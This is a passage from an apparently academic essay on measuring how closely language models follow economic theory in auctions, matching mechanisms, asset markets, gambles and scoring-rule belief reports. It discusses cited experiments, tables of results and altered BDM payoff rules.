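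The older models' mistakes were mostly different from people's. In a well-known experiment by Kagel and Levin, 67 percent of people's bids in second-price auctions were above the bidder's value and only 6 percent were below it. Among the models' bids that missed by more than 2 percent, 81 percent of GPT-4o's, 94 percent of Llama's and all of Gemini's were too low. Only Claude 3.5 Haiku usually overbid. A model that imitated the published record of human mistakes would have bid too high, so imitation doesn't explain most of these errors.

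Every prompt also contained the instruction "Your top priority is to place a bid that maximizes your expected profit." Shah and colleagues included it because laboratory experiments pay people according to their profits and encourage them to earn as much as they can. The instruction makes sense for comparing models with people, but it makes a model's preferences harder to identify, since the model may pursue profit only because it was told to.

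In the first-price auction, the textbook answer also depends on the instruction to maximize expected profit. Without it, a bidder who dislikes risk would rationally bid more than two thirds of her value, accepting less profit for a better chance of winning. GPT-5-mini's close match to the two-thirds formula therefore doesn't show its own attitude to risk. Shah and colleagues gave every bidder the same objective, so their results don't show how much of the accuracy depended on that instruction.

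GPT-5-mini was much less accurate in common-value auctions. In these auctions the item is worth the same to everyone, between $20 and $29, but each bidder sees only an estimate that can be off by up to $20. The bidder with the highest estimate has usually overestimated, and one who ignores this tends to pay too much, which economists call the winner's curse. GPT-5-mini missed the theoretical bid by 30.2 percent under first-price rules and 14.8 percent under second-price rules, with 30 bids in each case. The model and the instruction to maximize profit were the same as before. The calculation is harder, and training data may cover it less well, but the experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

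Shah and colleagues also ran an ascending clock auction, where the price rises in steps and each bidder says at every step whether to stay or leave. In every run, GPT-5-mini stated the dominant strategy but did not complete the step-by-step procedure, so it produced no usable bids. This may only be a failure to follow the required format, but a model might also behave this way if it treated the auction as an exercise that was finished once it had stated the solution.

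### The same incentives on a clock

A second study shows how much a model's distance from theory depends on the bidding format. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, tested four model families, choosing versions that could follow the task but still made enough mistakes to study. As before, three copies of a model bid against each other, with values drawn from whole-dollar amounts from $0 to $49. In one format, each bidder submitted a single sealed bid under second-price rules. In the other, a clock raised the price 50 cents at a time, and bidders did not learn when their rivals left.

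| Average bid minus value | Sealed bid | Ascending clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.5 | −$0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.6 | −$1.2 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.3 | −$0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.3 | −$0.3 |

All four models underbid on average in the sealed auction. These averages make some models look more accurate than they were, because bids that were too high cancel out bids that were too low. Claude's sealed bids were too high or too low by about $2 on average.

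Even large errors would cost a real bidder little. If both rivals bid their values, a bidder with a value of $30 can expect to earn about $3.75 by bidding truthfully. Bidding $5.30 too low, which was Gemma's average error, reduces that by about 31 cents, or 8 percent. The payoff curve is nearly as flat around the truthful bid as it is in BDM.

The clock auction makes the right choice easier to see. Suppose a bidder values the item at $30 and the price has reached $20. If she leaves, she gets nothing. If she stays and plans to leave at $30, the worst that can happen is that she gets nothing, so she can see that staying is safe without thinking about her rivals. The comparison is less obvious in the sealed auction, because a bid of $25 sometimes wins at a low price and earns a good profit, while a bid of $30 sometimes loses. To see that $30 is better, she has to compare the two bids for each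 possible set of rival bids. Economists call a mechanism obviously strategy-proof if, whenever an agent could depart from the recommended strategy, the worst outcome of following it is at least as good as the best outcome of departing.

The two formats have the same rule for who wins and what they pay, so a model that wanted the item would want it equally in both. The older models probably had trouble working out the sealed auction, which would explain the improvement better than a change in preference. If so, their low bids are poor evidence of an unusual preference, much as Cason and Plott warned about people.

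Zhu and colleagues also tested a matching mechanism called deferred acceptance. Students rank schools and apply to their first choice. Each school provisionally keeps the applicant with the highest priority and rejects the others. Rejected students apply to their next choice, and the process repeats until no one is rejected. Submitting one's true ranking is a dominant strategy. The prompt listed each student's true order of preference, so a model could give the textbook answer by copying it. The prompt also mentioned which schools were generally popular, which should not have affected the ranking a student submitted.

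Some models still changed the order. Gemini put 7.6 percent of school pairs in the wrong order, Claude 5.8 percent, Gemma 2.6 percent and GPT-4o 1.0 percent. GPT-4o made the fewest mistakes here, although it was the second least accurate in the sealed auction.

In another version, students said one at a time whether a particular school was their favorite among those left. Claude got 16 of 194 decisions wrong and Gemma got 3 of 210 wrong, while Gemini and GPT-4o made no mistakes. Zhu and colleagues caution against comparing these error rates with the ones for full rankings, since a wrong answer about one school isn't the same kind of error as putting two schools in the wrong order.

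### Better bids without better explanations

Sealed bids moved closer to theory when Zhu and colleagues added a short statement to the prompt explaining that the bid determines whether a bidder wins but not what she pays. The average error, ignoring direction, fell from $3.20 to $1.95. Explaining what happens when a bidder wins and when she loses lowered it to $1.29. In the matching task, telling students that a rejection only sends them on to their next choice cut the share of misordered pairs from 4.2 percent to 0.2 percent.

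The two auction improvements are less certain than their size suggests. Each was statistically significant by itself, but neither remained significant at the usual 5 percent level after Zhu and colleagues corrected for all twenty prompts they had tried. They also failed a stricter check that treated the four model families as four observations.

Before bidding, each model wrote a short plan, and Zhu and colleagues searched 21,990 of these for signs of strategic understanding. Telling models that a bid doesn't set the price improved their bids, but none of the 600 plans written after that advice repeated the idea in a form that the search could detect. The share that correctly restated the payment rule fell from 3.9 to 2.8 percent. Asking models to consider the worst case raised the share of plans that mentioned worst cases from 2 to 43 percent, but the average bidding error barely changed,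 from $3.24 to $3.07.

A keyword search can miss a point phrased in unexpected words, so Zhu and colleagues had another model read a sample of the plans. It found an explanation of why truthful bidding is safe in only 2.7 percent of the plans from the four main models.

When a plan named a dollar amount, however, the bid nearly always matched it. The most common plan was to bid a little below value to leave some profit, which is good advice in a first-price auction but wrong in a second-price one. GPT-4o stated this intention in 66 percent of its plans for first-price auctions, 68 percent for second-price auctions and 60 percent for third-price auctions, where the winner pays the third-highest bid. Its bids averaged between 82 and 88 percent of value in all three, although the equilibrium bid in a third-price auction with three bidders is twice one's value. GPT-4o evidently applied one rule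 of thumb rather than working out each auction, and the rule resembles the first-price confusion that Cason and Plott suspected in human sellers.

Prompting the older models to reason about the wrong thing made them perform worse. Asking them to predict what the other bidders would do raised the average error from $3.16 to $3.93. Telling them to be cautious about risk raised it from $3.20 to $4.71, even though risk attitudes don't affect the best bid in this auction. In the matching task, asking students to think one rejection ahead raised the error rate from 4.2 to 7.8 percent.

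The advice shaped the models' bids but left almost no trace in what they wrote, so an experimenter can't assume that a bid explained without economic vocabulary is free of textbook influence. Strategic language is also unreliable evidence of a good bid, since a plan full of it can accompany a poor one.

### More capable models and one rewording

Zhu and colleagues ran the same auctions on GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under the standard description of the second-price auction, the average error was about 3 cents, which left no room for the helpful advice to improve the bids.

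These models' plans also differed from those of older models. A formal argument that truthful bidding is a dominant strategy was the main content of 55 percent of GPT-5's plans, 43 percent of Claude Sonnet 5's, 36 percent of GPT-5 mini's and 12 percent of Gemini 2.5 Flash's, but never more than 1.2 percent of an older model's. Zhu and colleagues compare such plans to a solved mathematics problem. A textbook-rational answer would look like this, although such plans don't rule out a preference.

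One change of wording made some models less accurate. In the new description, each bidder faced a "price to win" equal to the highest bid by anyone else, and paid that price if her own bid was higher. This is the second-price rule without the words "second-highest". Claude Sonnet 5 had been bidding its exact value, but under this description its bids were off by $8.70 on average. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average error rose from $0.12 to $2.24, while GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini were unaffected.

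Claude Sonnet 5's plans show where its bids came from. In 145 of them, mostly from the reworded version, it derived the equilibrium of a first-price auction and concluded that it should bid (n − 1)/n of its value, where n is the number of bidders. With three bidders, this bid is a third too low, or about $8 on an average value of $24.50, close to the error Zhu and colleagues measured.

The payoffs had not changed. The model may have matched the description to the wrong auction and recalled that auction's answer, or misread the payment rule and then calculated correctly. Either way, its bid followed the theory of a different auction. A preference for the item doesn't explain this error, and the error makes it more likely that the model's exact bids under the usual wording came from knowledge of a familiar problem.

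### Asset prices, beliefs and gambles

The phrase "textbook-rational" appears in work on asset markets. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) adapted an experiment in which people reliably produce price bubbles. Traders start with cash and four shares and trade for 30 periods. Each period, a share pays a dividend of 0.4 or 1 with equal probability, averaging 0.7, and cash earns 5 percent interest. At the end, the experimenters buy back every share for 14. A share is therefore worth 14 throughout to a risk-neutral trader, because 14 in cash also earns 0.7 per period.

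Each market had 20 copies of one model, each prompted to maximize its profit. The market price typically differed from 14 by about 0.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.9 for GPT-4o, measured as the root mean squared gap. The same measure was about 21 for the average price in 19 human markets. Henning and colleagues concluded that the models generally took a textbook-rational approach.

That summary fits those two models better than the other four. Grok-2's price rose into a bubble and crashed, and GPT-3.5's kept rising. Their typical errors were about 4 and 5, far smaller than in the human markets but not close to theory. Mistral Large had a smaller bubble. Gemini 1.5 Pro traded well below 14 before recovering. A risk-averse trader would pay somewhat less than 14, but Gemini's prices fell further below 14 than Henning and colleagues saw in any human market. When all six models traded together,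 the price stayed near 14 in two of three markets and formed a bubble in the third. All six models are older, so the result is most useful for showing how much models given the same prompt can differ.

How closely a model follows the textbook answer also depends on the kind of question. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave models from 2023 and 2024 questions that psychologists had designed to reveal human biases. On questions about beliefs, which have a correct answer under the laws of probability, larger and more advanced models gave more rational answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten right, compared with five for the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash and two for the older Gemini 1.0 Pro. On questions about preferences, such as choices between gambles, larger and more advanced models gave less rational, more human-like answers. Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human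 answer to four questions out of six, the smaller Claude 3 Haiku to three and the older Claude 2 to one.

One of the preference questions, from Kahneman and Tversky, has two parts. In the first, people receive $1,000 and choose between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000 or nothing. In the second, they receive $2,000 and choose between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. Both parts offer the same final amounts, $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain amount in the first part and the gamble in the second, which violates expected utility theory if utility depends on the final amount.

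Larger models follow textbooks on questions about beliefs, and they may also be doing so when they choose between gambles as people do. Textbooks include the human answer too, usually right next to the rational one, so a model that gives it could be repeating a famous result rather than showing something like a human preference. Bini and colleagues conjecture instead that training on human feedback makes larger models' choices more human. Their study doesn't test either explanation. They found that telling a model to think like a rational investor who uses expected utility made its answers somewhat more rational, so its answers are not entirely fixed.

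### A game that reasoning models don't play by the book

Newer models provide clear counter-evidence in a variant of matching pennies. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, used a game from Goeree and Holt in which the row player wants to match the column player and the column player wants to avoid a match. With the largest prize, one version paid these dollar amounts, with the row player's first:

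| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | 80, 10 | 10, 20 |
| Row plays Bottom | 10, 20 | 20, 10 |

In equilibrium, each player randomizes so that the other expects the same payoff from either choice. If Row plays Top with probability p, Column expects 10p + 20(1 − p) from Left and 20p + 10(1 − p) from Right. These are equal only when p is one half, so Row plays Top half the time. The prize of 80 doesn't affect this probability because it goes to Row, but it does affect Column's strategy. If Column plays Left with probability q, Row expects 10 + 70q from Top and 20 − 10q from Bottom, which are equal when q is one eighth.

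People didn't follow the textbook answer in Goeree and Holt's experiment, where 96 percent chose Top at the highest prize. Foster tested six models with reasoning switched on, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and they chose Top in 95 to 99.7 percent of replies. The prompt described the payoffs, labeled the actions with neutral letters and asked for a choice, without telling the models to maximize their earnings.

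The models' replies showed knowledge of the theory. Foster read a random sample of 68 replies to the games with larger prizes. All 16 from Gemma 4, all 12 from Qwen3.8 and all 20 from Claude Haiku playing Column computed the equilibrium and then argued for picking a single action. In one reply, Gemma 4 wrote that it ought to be flipping a coin, but chose Top because it had to pick something.

Choosing Top once is not a mistake against an opponent who plays the equilibrium, because Row then does equally well with Top and Bottom. Over many replies, an opponent who expects Top can play Right and win. But GPT-6 Luna played Left in about 23 percent of its replies as Column, well above the equilibrium rate of one eighth, so Top was the better choice for anyone facing it.

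The models fail partly because they cannot randomize. In a separate task with no opponent, Foster told models to choose one letter with a stated probability and the other the rest of the time. When the probabilities were unequal, Claude Haiku and Gemini always chose the more likely letter, and GPT-6 Luna did so in all but 6 of 960 replies. Giving all six models access to a random number generator largely fixed this.

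In the game, the generator helped only the models that used it. Claude Haiku used it in nearly every decision, and its choice frequencies differed from the equilibrium by 2.2 percentage points on average. Exact equilibrium play would produce an average difference of 1.9 points by chance. Gemma 4 used the generator in only 7 percent of decisions at the two higher prizes and kept choosing Top.

A model can know the textbook answer and still not act on it. A model that chooses Top 99 percent of the time may want the larger prize, or it may have worked out the theory, been unable to randomize, and settled on the option with the biggest number. An experimenter looking for preferences could easily assume the first explanation.

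Averages can also make models appear to follow the textbook answer when they don't. When Row's prize for matching on Top was no larger than the one for matching on Bottom, all six models chose Top about half the time, as theory prescribes. But in all 1,440 of its replies as Row, Gemma 4 picked whichever action came first in the prompt, and the other models did almost the same. The average was one half only because Foster listed each action first equally often.

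Comparing buying and selling prices would be a useful further test. In standard theory, the most an agent would pay for a cheap good and the least it would accept for it should be nearly equal. People usually ask for more when they sell, which economists call the endowment effect. Both the theory and the human pattern are well known, so a model could produce either from memory. A model that asked less to sell a jar of honey than it would pay for one would match neither the theory nor the human pattern. Anyone could also exploit it by buying the honey from it for $3 and selling it back for $4. Such answers would be evidence against textbook-rational answering, but they would be hard to interpret as a preference for honey or for money.

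### Measuring the distance for one model and one mechanism

Experimenters can rely on a published figure for how closely a model follows theory only if it comes from the same model, the same mechanism and nearly the same wording. A change in wording that helps people can help one model and hurt another. Shah and colleagues described a sealed second-price bid as the price at which the bidder automatically leaves a rising-clock auction. This description leads people to bid more truthfully, but the share of bids within 2 percent of value rose from 28 to 45 percent for GPT-4o and fell from 62 to 37 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

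It is easy to measure how closely a model follows the textbook answer. For a BDM task, the experimenter can assign the model many different induced values, state the rule in the usual way and record the bids. It helps to repeat this with the options in a different order, with the rule in unfamiliar words and without any instruction to maximize profit. If accuracy drops without that instruction, the model was accurate partly because it was following the instruction. The results should include the absolute size of the errors for each wording, because averages hid important patterns in Foster's game and the sealed auctions.

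Repeated answers to the same prompt add little evidence about how often a model errs. Zhu and colleagues found that about 40 percent of the plans in their sealed second-price auctions were exact copies of others from the same model, prompt and value. If n independent bids are all correct, the error rate is below roughly 3/n with 95 percent confidence. A hundred correct bids would therefore put it below about 3 percent, but only if they came from a hundred different values or wordings.

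If the model follows the textbook answer almost exactly, the experimenter needs a different design. Using a model that makes many mistakes doesn't solve the problem, because a model could want an item without knowing how to bid for it. When such a model bids truthfully, it may have understood the rule that time or just been lucky.

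## Belief reports when the model is told the scoring rule

Beliefs seem easier to elicit than values, because a model can estimate the chance of rain without wanting anything and an experimenter can compare the estimate with what happens. A scoring rule gives no incentive to a model with no interest in its score, but announcing the rule adds a few sentences to the prompt, and those may still change the report.

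### Proper and improper rules

Let y be 1 if an event occurs and 0 if it doesn't, and let r be the reported probability. The quadratic rule pays 1 − (r − y)². Someone who believes that the event has probability p expects a score of

p[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p)[1 − r²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)².

Only the last term depends on the report. It is zero when r = p and lowers the expected score for any other report, so the honest report is the only optimal one and the rule is proper.

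The linear rule pays 1 − |r − y|. It also gives more for reports closer to the outcome, but it is not proper. The expected score is

pr + (1 − p)(1 − r) = 1 − p + (2p − 1)r,

which is a straight line in r. If p is above one half, the line rises all the way to r = 1. If p is below one half, the best report is 0. Here are the expected scores for someone whose belief is 0.7:

| Report | Quadratic rule | Linear rule |
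|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| 0.7 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| 0.8 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Under the linear rule, an agent whose belief is 0.7 expects a score of 0.58 if it reports 0.7 and 0.70 if it reports 1, so it exaggerates if it wants to maximize its score. That gain of 0.12 is much larger than the 0.01 it would lose under the quadratic rule by misreporting its belief by 0.1. The expected score under the quadratic rule is nearly as flat around the honest report as the expected payoff in BDM is around the truthful bid.

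### Switching the rule

An experimenter can test what a model is responding to by asking it the same questions in separate conversations under the quadratic rule, under the linear rule and with no rule. If the model maximizes its expected score, its reports under the quadratic rule should roughly match those with no rule, and its reports under the linear rule should jump to 0 or 1. If it reacts to the words "scoring rule", for instance by becoming more cautious, its reports should change in much the same way under both rules. If it answers without regard to the score, its reports should be the same in all three conditions.

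The test needs few answers per question because the predicted jump is large. If repeated answers to one question have a standard deviation of 0.1, about two answers per version would in principle be enough to detect a jump from 0.7 to 1. The experimenter still needs a few dozen different questions to show that the pattern is general. The prompt also shouldn't ask for an honest or best estimate, because under the linear rule that request conflicts with maximizing the score.

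A clear jump to 0 and 1 would show that the formula affects the model's answers, but not that the model wants a high score, because it could recall or calculate the best report without wanting one. The absence of a jump would not show that the model is indifferent to its score. Developers train models to be honest, so a model could care about its score but care more about stating probabilities it considers accurate.

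### People report less truthfully when they see the incentives

Describing the incentives can make reports worse, even for people who want the prize. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, studied a version of the quadratic rule that rewards reports with a chance of winning a fixed prize instead of with money. This removes risk aversion as a problem, since anyone who wants the prize should want the highest overall chance of winning it.

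In one experiment, the computer selected a red or a blue urn, and participants reported how likely red was. Their screens showed the probability of red, such as 8 in 10, which was the correct report. A report of q gave them a chance of 1 − (1 − q)² of winning $8 if the urn was red and 1 − q² if it was blue.

All participants read that their most accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning. One group also saw the chances of winning for each report they considered, while another group of 60 did not. The group that saw the chances gave a false report 41.5 percent of the time, compared with 21.7 percent for the other group. When the two urns were not equally likely, the rates were 52.8 and 20.3 percent.

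Many of the extra false reports were too close to 50 percent. Suppose the chance of red is 80 percent. Lowering the report from 80 to 70 percent reduces the chance of winning from 96 to 91 percent if the urn is red, but raises it from 36 to 51 percent if the urn is blue. The overall chance of winning falls only from 84 to 83 percent, and the change looks like an improvement to someone who doesn't weight the two cases by their probabilities. Some participants said afterward that they liked reporting 50 percent because it gave them a 75 percent chance of winning whichever urn came up.

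Danz and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways. When they gave people a calculator that showed the overall chance of winning, the rate of false reports fell to 32.5 percent, which was not a statistically significant drop, but the pull toward one half disappeared. Another group learned about the incentives only from feedback after each round, and its rate of false reports rose from 21.7 percent in the first two rounds to 34.2 percent in the last two. Finally, they dropped the belief question and let people choose among the pairs of winning chances. Most did not pick the pair with the highest overall chance, which suggests that the incentives themselves led people away from the truth. In a later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) concluded that the most popular ways of eliciting beliefs discourage truthful reports.

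An experimenter therefore can't assume that a model's reports become more honest when the prompt describes a proper scoring rule. The model may avoid the human mistake if it can do the algebra, or reproduce it if it imitates experimental subjects. The safest approach is to test the description first on questions where the prompt states the correct probability, and compare the results with reports from a prompt that doesn't mention a score.

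The most accurate group in this experiment was told only that honest reporting pays, without the scoring formula. Giving this instruction may be good practice with people, but it is less useful for studying a model's preferences because it gives the model the textbook answer. An honest report afterward may just be compliance.

### Announcing a rule to language models

As part of a larger study of medical judgments, *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts with and without a scoring rule. It tested DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning. The models read short descriptions of patients and gave the probability of structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in a child or colic in a crying infant. Each condition had 200 cases, with five repetitions.

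The plain prompt asked only for the probability. Another prompt added that the squared difference between the estimate and the true outcome would determine the loss, which amounts to the quadratic rule. These are the averages over the four conditions:

| Model | Standard deviation of repeated answers to the plain prompt | Typical change after announcing the squared-error rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.089 | 0.070 |
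| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.110 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.091 | 0.095 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.097 | 0.218 |

For every model except Llama, announcing the rule changed the reports about as much as repeating the plain question did. The announcement may still have had a small effect, because the second column compares averages over repetitions, which should vary less than single answers.

A third prompt stated the linear rule, under which the loss is the absolute difference between the report and the outcome. In the heart disease task, the reports of GPT-5 with high reasoning differed from its plain reports by 0.044 under this rule and 0.046 under the squared-error rule. If a model's beliefs were spread evenly between 0 and 1 and it moved each report to 0 or 1, whichever was nearer, the typical change would be about 0.29. GPT-5 evidently did not exaggerate its reports as a score-seeking agent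 would.

Llama's reports in the same task moved by 0.242 under the linear rule and 0.240 under the squared-error rule, as one would expect if Llama reacted to the announcement of a rule and not to its formula. But both numbers measure only distance from the plain reports, so the two rules could have moved the reports in opposite directions. Ruling that out would require the individual reports.

Yamin and colleagues count stable reports across the two rules as a sign of coherence, because a belief shouldn't depend on how it will be scored. But for an agent trying to maximize its score, the same stability would be a mistake under the linear rule. The experiment can't show which interpretation is right for these models, because both announcements also asked for the model's best probability estimate, which gave the models a good reason to ignore the formula.

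Telling models how to reason changed their reports more than telling them how they would be scored. DeepSeek's reports on heart disease moved by 0.252 when it was told to use Bayesian reasoning, starting from how common the condition is and then updating on the evidence, and by 0.083 when it was told the squared-error rule.

### Beliefs and actions in separate conversations

The study's main purpose was to test whether the reported probabilities could be the beliefs behind a model's decisions. In a separate conversation, Yamin and colleagues gave the model the same patient description and asked whether it could make a diagnosis and what it would decide if it had to. They combined the two answers into one of three actions: yes, no or defer. In human experiments, stating a belief can influence the decision that follows, but with a model, starting a new conversation prevents this.

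The researchers did not assume a particular utility function for the model, because they think the usual assumption that more money is better is hard to justify for a language model. Instead, they looked for patterns that should hold whatever the model's preferences are.

Suppose a model with belief p chooses the action a with the highest value of

p·u(a, 1) + (1 − p)·u(a, 0) + ε(a),

where u(a, 1) and u(a, 0) are the unknown utilities of the action when the patient does and doesn't have the condition, and ε(a) is random noise unrelated to the patient. The patient's condition affects this choice only through p. Once the experimenter knows p, learning whether the patient was really ill should not help predict what the model did. This still holds if the model distorts probabilities, as people do when they give small risks too much weight.

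The test would fail if, among all the patients for whom a model reported 0.6, it diagnosed 70 percent of those who were ill but only 50 percent of those who were healthy. The model never saw who was ill, so its decisions must have used something in the descriptions that the 0.6 left out.

All 16 combinations of model and condition failed the test. In each, a statistical measure of how much the outcome reveals about the action, given the belief, was reliably above zero. To judge the size of the failures, Yamin and colleagues trained a program to predict the model's action from its reported probability, then gave the program the true outcome as well. The table shows how much adding the outcome reduced the prediction error.

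| Condition | GPT-5, high reasoning | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | DeepSeek R1 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 4.2% | 16.4% | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| Colic | 11.5% | 14.8% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Fever | 4.7% | 12.7% | 22.8% | 8.4% |
| Diabetes | 0.2% | 2.8% | −2.4% | 12.3% |

GPT-5's reports matched its decisions better when it reasoned more. The two measures sometimes give different results. For example, Llama's judgments about colic failed worst on the statistical measure, but the outcome hardly improved the prediction.

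These failures can occur even if a model isn't hiding its beliefs. Repeated answers to the same probability question differed by about 0.1, and a noisy report will leave out some of what guides the decision even if it is right on average. The model may also weigh errors differently for different patients, such as by being more cautious with older ones. Yamin and colleagues tried to allow for this by including the patient's details when predicting the decision, but the outcome still improved the prediction in 12 of the 16 cases. The model's decision depends only on the description and chance, so a predictor that made full use of the description should gain nothing from the outcome. The remaining improvement probably reflects the predictor's limitations.

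A second test was whether a model says yes more often as its reported probability rises. When the choice was between yes and no, models nearly always did, and only Llama's diabetes judgments showed significant violations. Decisions to defer followed reported probabilities less consistently, but GPT-5 with high reasoning had no significant violations in any comparison.

Overall, the reports were imperfect but useful guides to what the models would do. Passing both tests would have shown only that some agent with the reported beliefs and some set of utilities could have behaved this way, not that the model is such an agent. Yamin and colleagues point out that an agent that reports random numbers and acts at random would pass the first test, because its actions, like its reports, carry no information about the outcome.

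### Inferring a belief from nine decisions

*Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) took the opposite approach to utility and stated the costs of errors in the prompt. Each model saw a table of earlier cases, with up to five yes-or-no features and an outcome, followed by a new case. In one conversation it reported the probability of a positive outcome under the quadratic rule. In others it decided whether to label the case positive, given the costs of a false positive and a false negative.

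The two costs always added up to 10. For a model with belief p, a positive label has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the false-positive cost, and a negative label has an expected cost of p times the false-negative cost. So the positive label is better when p is above the false-positive cost divided by 10. Sun and colleagues set this threshold to nine values, from 0.1 to 0.9. A model with a belief of 0.64 should choose the positive label at thresholds up to 0.6 and the negative label from 0.7 on, so the point where it switches shows its belief to within a tenth.

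The quadratic rule is closely related to these decisions. Suppose an agent with belief r faces every threshold t between 0 and 1, with a penalty of t for a false positive and 1 − t for a false negative. If the outcome is negative (y = 0), the agent loses t at each threshold below r, which adds up to r²/2. If the outcome is positive (y = 1), it loses 1 − t at each threshold above r, which adds up to (1 − r)²/2. In both cases, the total is half the squared error (r − y)². To do well on both the decisions and the quadratic rule, an agent should therefore report the same belief that its decisions reveal.

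GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning switched exactly once in every case, so its decisions always implied a single belief. Without reasoning, it did so in 82 to 90 percent of cases, depending on the number of features. Qwen 3.6 without reasoning did so in 71 percent of cases with no features and 45 percent with five. In the cases with a single switch, reported and revealed beliefs were closest for GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash with high reasoning. This comparison makes the weaker models look better than they are, because it excludes their most inconsistent decisions.

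Sun and colleagues also split each model's losses into two parts. Belief loss is the extra loss from acting on the reported probability instead of the correct one. The optimization residual is the extra loss from the model's actual decisions compared with the decisions that follow from its reported probability, and it is negative when the actual decisions are better. With zero or one feature, several models made no errors that increased their loss when they reasoned. The table gives the results for five features, as a share of the largest possible loss. "More" means high or medium reasoning, and "less" means none, minimal or low.

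| Model | Belief loss, more reasoning | Belief loss, less reasoning | Residual, more reasoning | Residual, less reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.017 | 0.015 | 0.005 | 0.019 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.029 | 0.014 | 0.000 | 0.043 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.020 | 0.016 | −0.002 | 0.004 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.026 | 0.016 | −0.010 | 0.003 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.002 | 0.016 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.022 | 0.011 | 0.002 | 0.034 |
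| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.010 | 0.004 |

Many of the small differences mean little because most of these figures are uncertain by 0.003 to 0.007. More reasoning clearly brought decisions closer to the reported beliefs for both GPT models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Qwen 3.6, which Sun and colleagues tested only without reasoning, had a residual of 0.061.

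Reasoning seems to have made some beliefs worse when measured against the true probability, which depended only on how many features were present. The prompt didn't mention this, so a model could reasonably count only the earlier cases that matched the new one exactly. Measured against those exact matches, GPT-5.4 Mini's belief loss was about 0.011 with reasoning and 0.034 without, which reverses the order in the table.

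To find out why beliefs and decisions differed, Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the probability it had reported and asked only for the decision. With medium reasoning, it always chose the action that the probability implied, up from 98.4 percent of the time when it gave the probability and the decision in separate conversations. Without reasoning, it did so 87.7 percent of the time, barely more than the 87.0 percent in separate conversations. Without reasoning, then, the model apparently had trouble turning a probability into a decision, so a mismatch was poor evidence that it had misreported its belief.

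### What agreement shows

When a model's reported and revealed beliefs agree, the report helps predict what the model will do, but this agreement isn't guaranteed. Sun and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to make better decisions about hail warnings, which lowered its total loss by 0.184 but its belief loss by only 0.020. Training it to report better probabilities lowered its belief loss by 0.125, but lowered its total loss by only 0.024 when it made its decisions in separate conversations.

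But agreement doesn't show that a model wants a high score or low costs. The prompts in the main benchmark stated that reporting the true probability earns the highest expected score, and they told the model to choose the label with the lower expected cost. A model can produce the same agreement by treating both tasks as exercises, in which it estimates a frequency from the table, reports it, and compares it with the threshold. Because the prompts always stated the quadratic rule, the benchmark also can't show whether the rule affected the reports.

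Yamin and colleagues' diagnosis task could reveal more about a model's preferences, because the prompt did not say how bad each kind of error would be and so set no correct threshold for saying yes. If a model says yes at a probability of 0.3 for one disease but only at 0.6 for another, those thresholds came from neither the prompt nor the theory of scoring rules, though they might have come from medical guidelines in the training data. Sun and colleagues cite a follow-up in which Yamin's group inferred such trade-offs from models' beliefs and decisions. When a user specified different trade-offs, the models tended to fall back on their own, which is hard to explain if they were simply obeying the prompt.

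## Changing the rules so that the familiar answer is wrong

In a standard BDM task, a model that has memorized "bid your value" and a model that works out the best bid will both bid 6 for an item valued at 6. An experimenter can distinguish them by changing one payoff rule so that 6 no longer earns the most, while keeping the rest of the standard description. A model that repeats the known result will still bid 6. A model that calculates, or that acts on a desire for the payoff, should move to the new optimum. The linear scoring rule allows the same test for belief reports.

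### Altered versions of BDM

Suppose we change only the amount the buyer pays. The token is still worth 6, every price between 0 and 10 is still equally likely, and the buyer still gets the token if her bid is at least as high as the price.

In one version, she pays her own bid. She buys with probability b/10 and gains 6 − b when she does, so her expected payoff is

b(6 − b)/10.

The slope is (6 − 2b)/10, which is zero at b = 3. Her best bid is 3, which earns 0.9 on average, while a bid of 6 earns nothing.

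In the other version, she pays the average of her bid and the drawn price. At a price of p, she gains 6 − (b + p)/2. Adding this up over all prices from 0 to b and dividing by the ten units of possible prices gives

(6b − 3b²/4)/10.

The slope is (6 − 3b/2)/10, so her best bid is 4. It earns 1.2 on average, compared with 0.9 for a bid of 6.

| Bid | Pays the price (standard BDM) | Pays the average of bid and price | Pays the bid |
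|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 1.35 | 1.125 | **0.90** |
| 4 | 1.60 | **1.20** | 0.80 |
| 5 | 1.75 | 1.125 | 0.50 |
| 6 | **1.80** | 0.90 | 0 |
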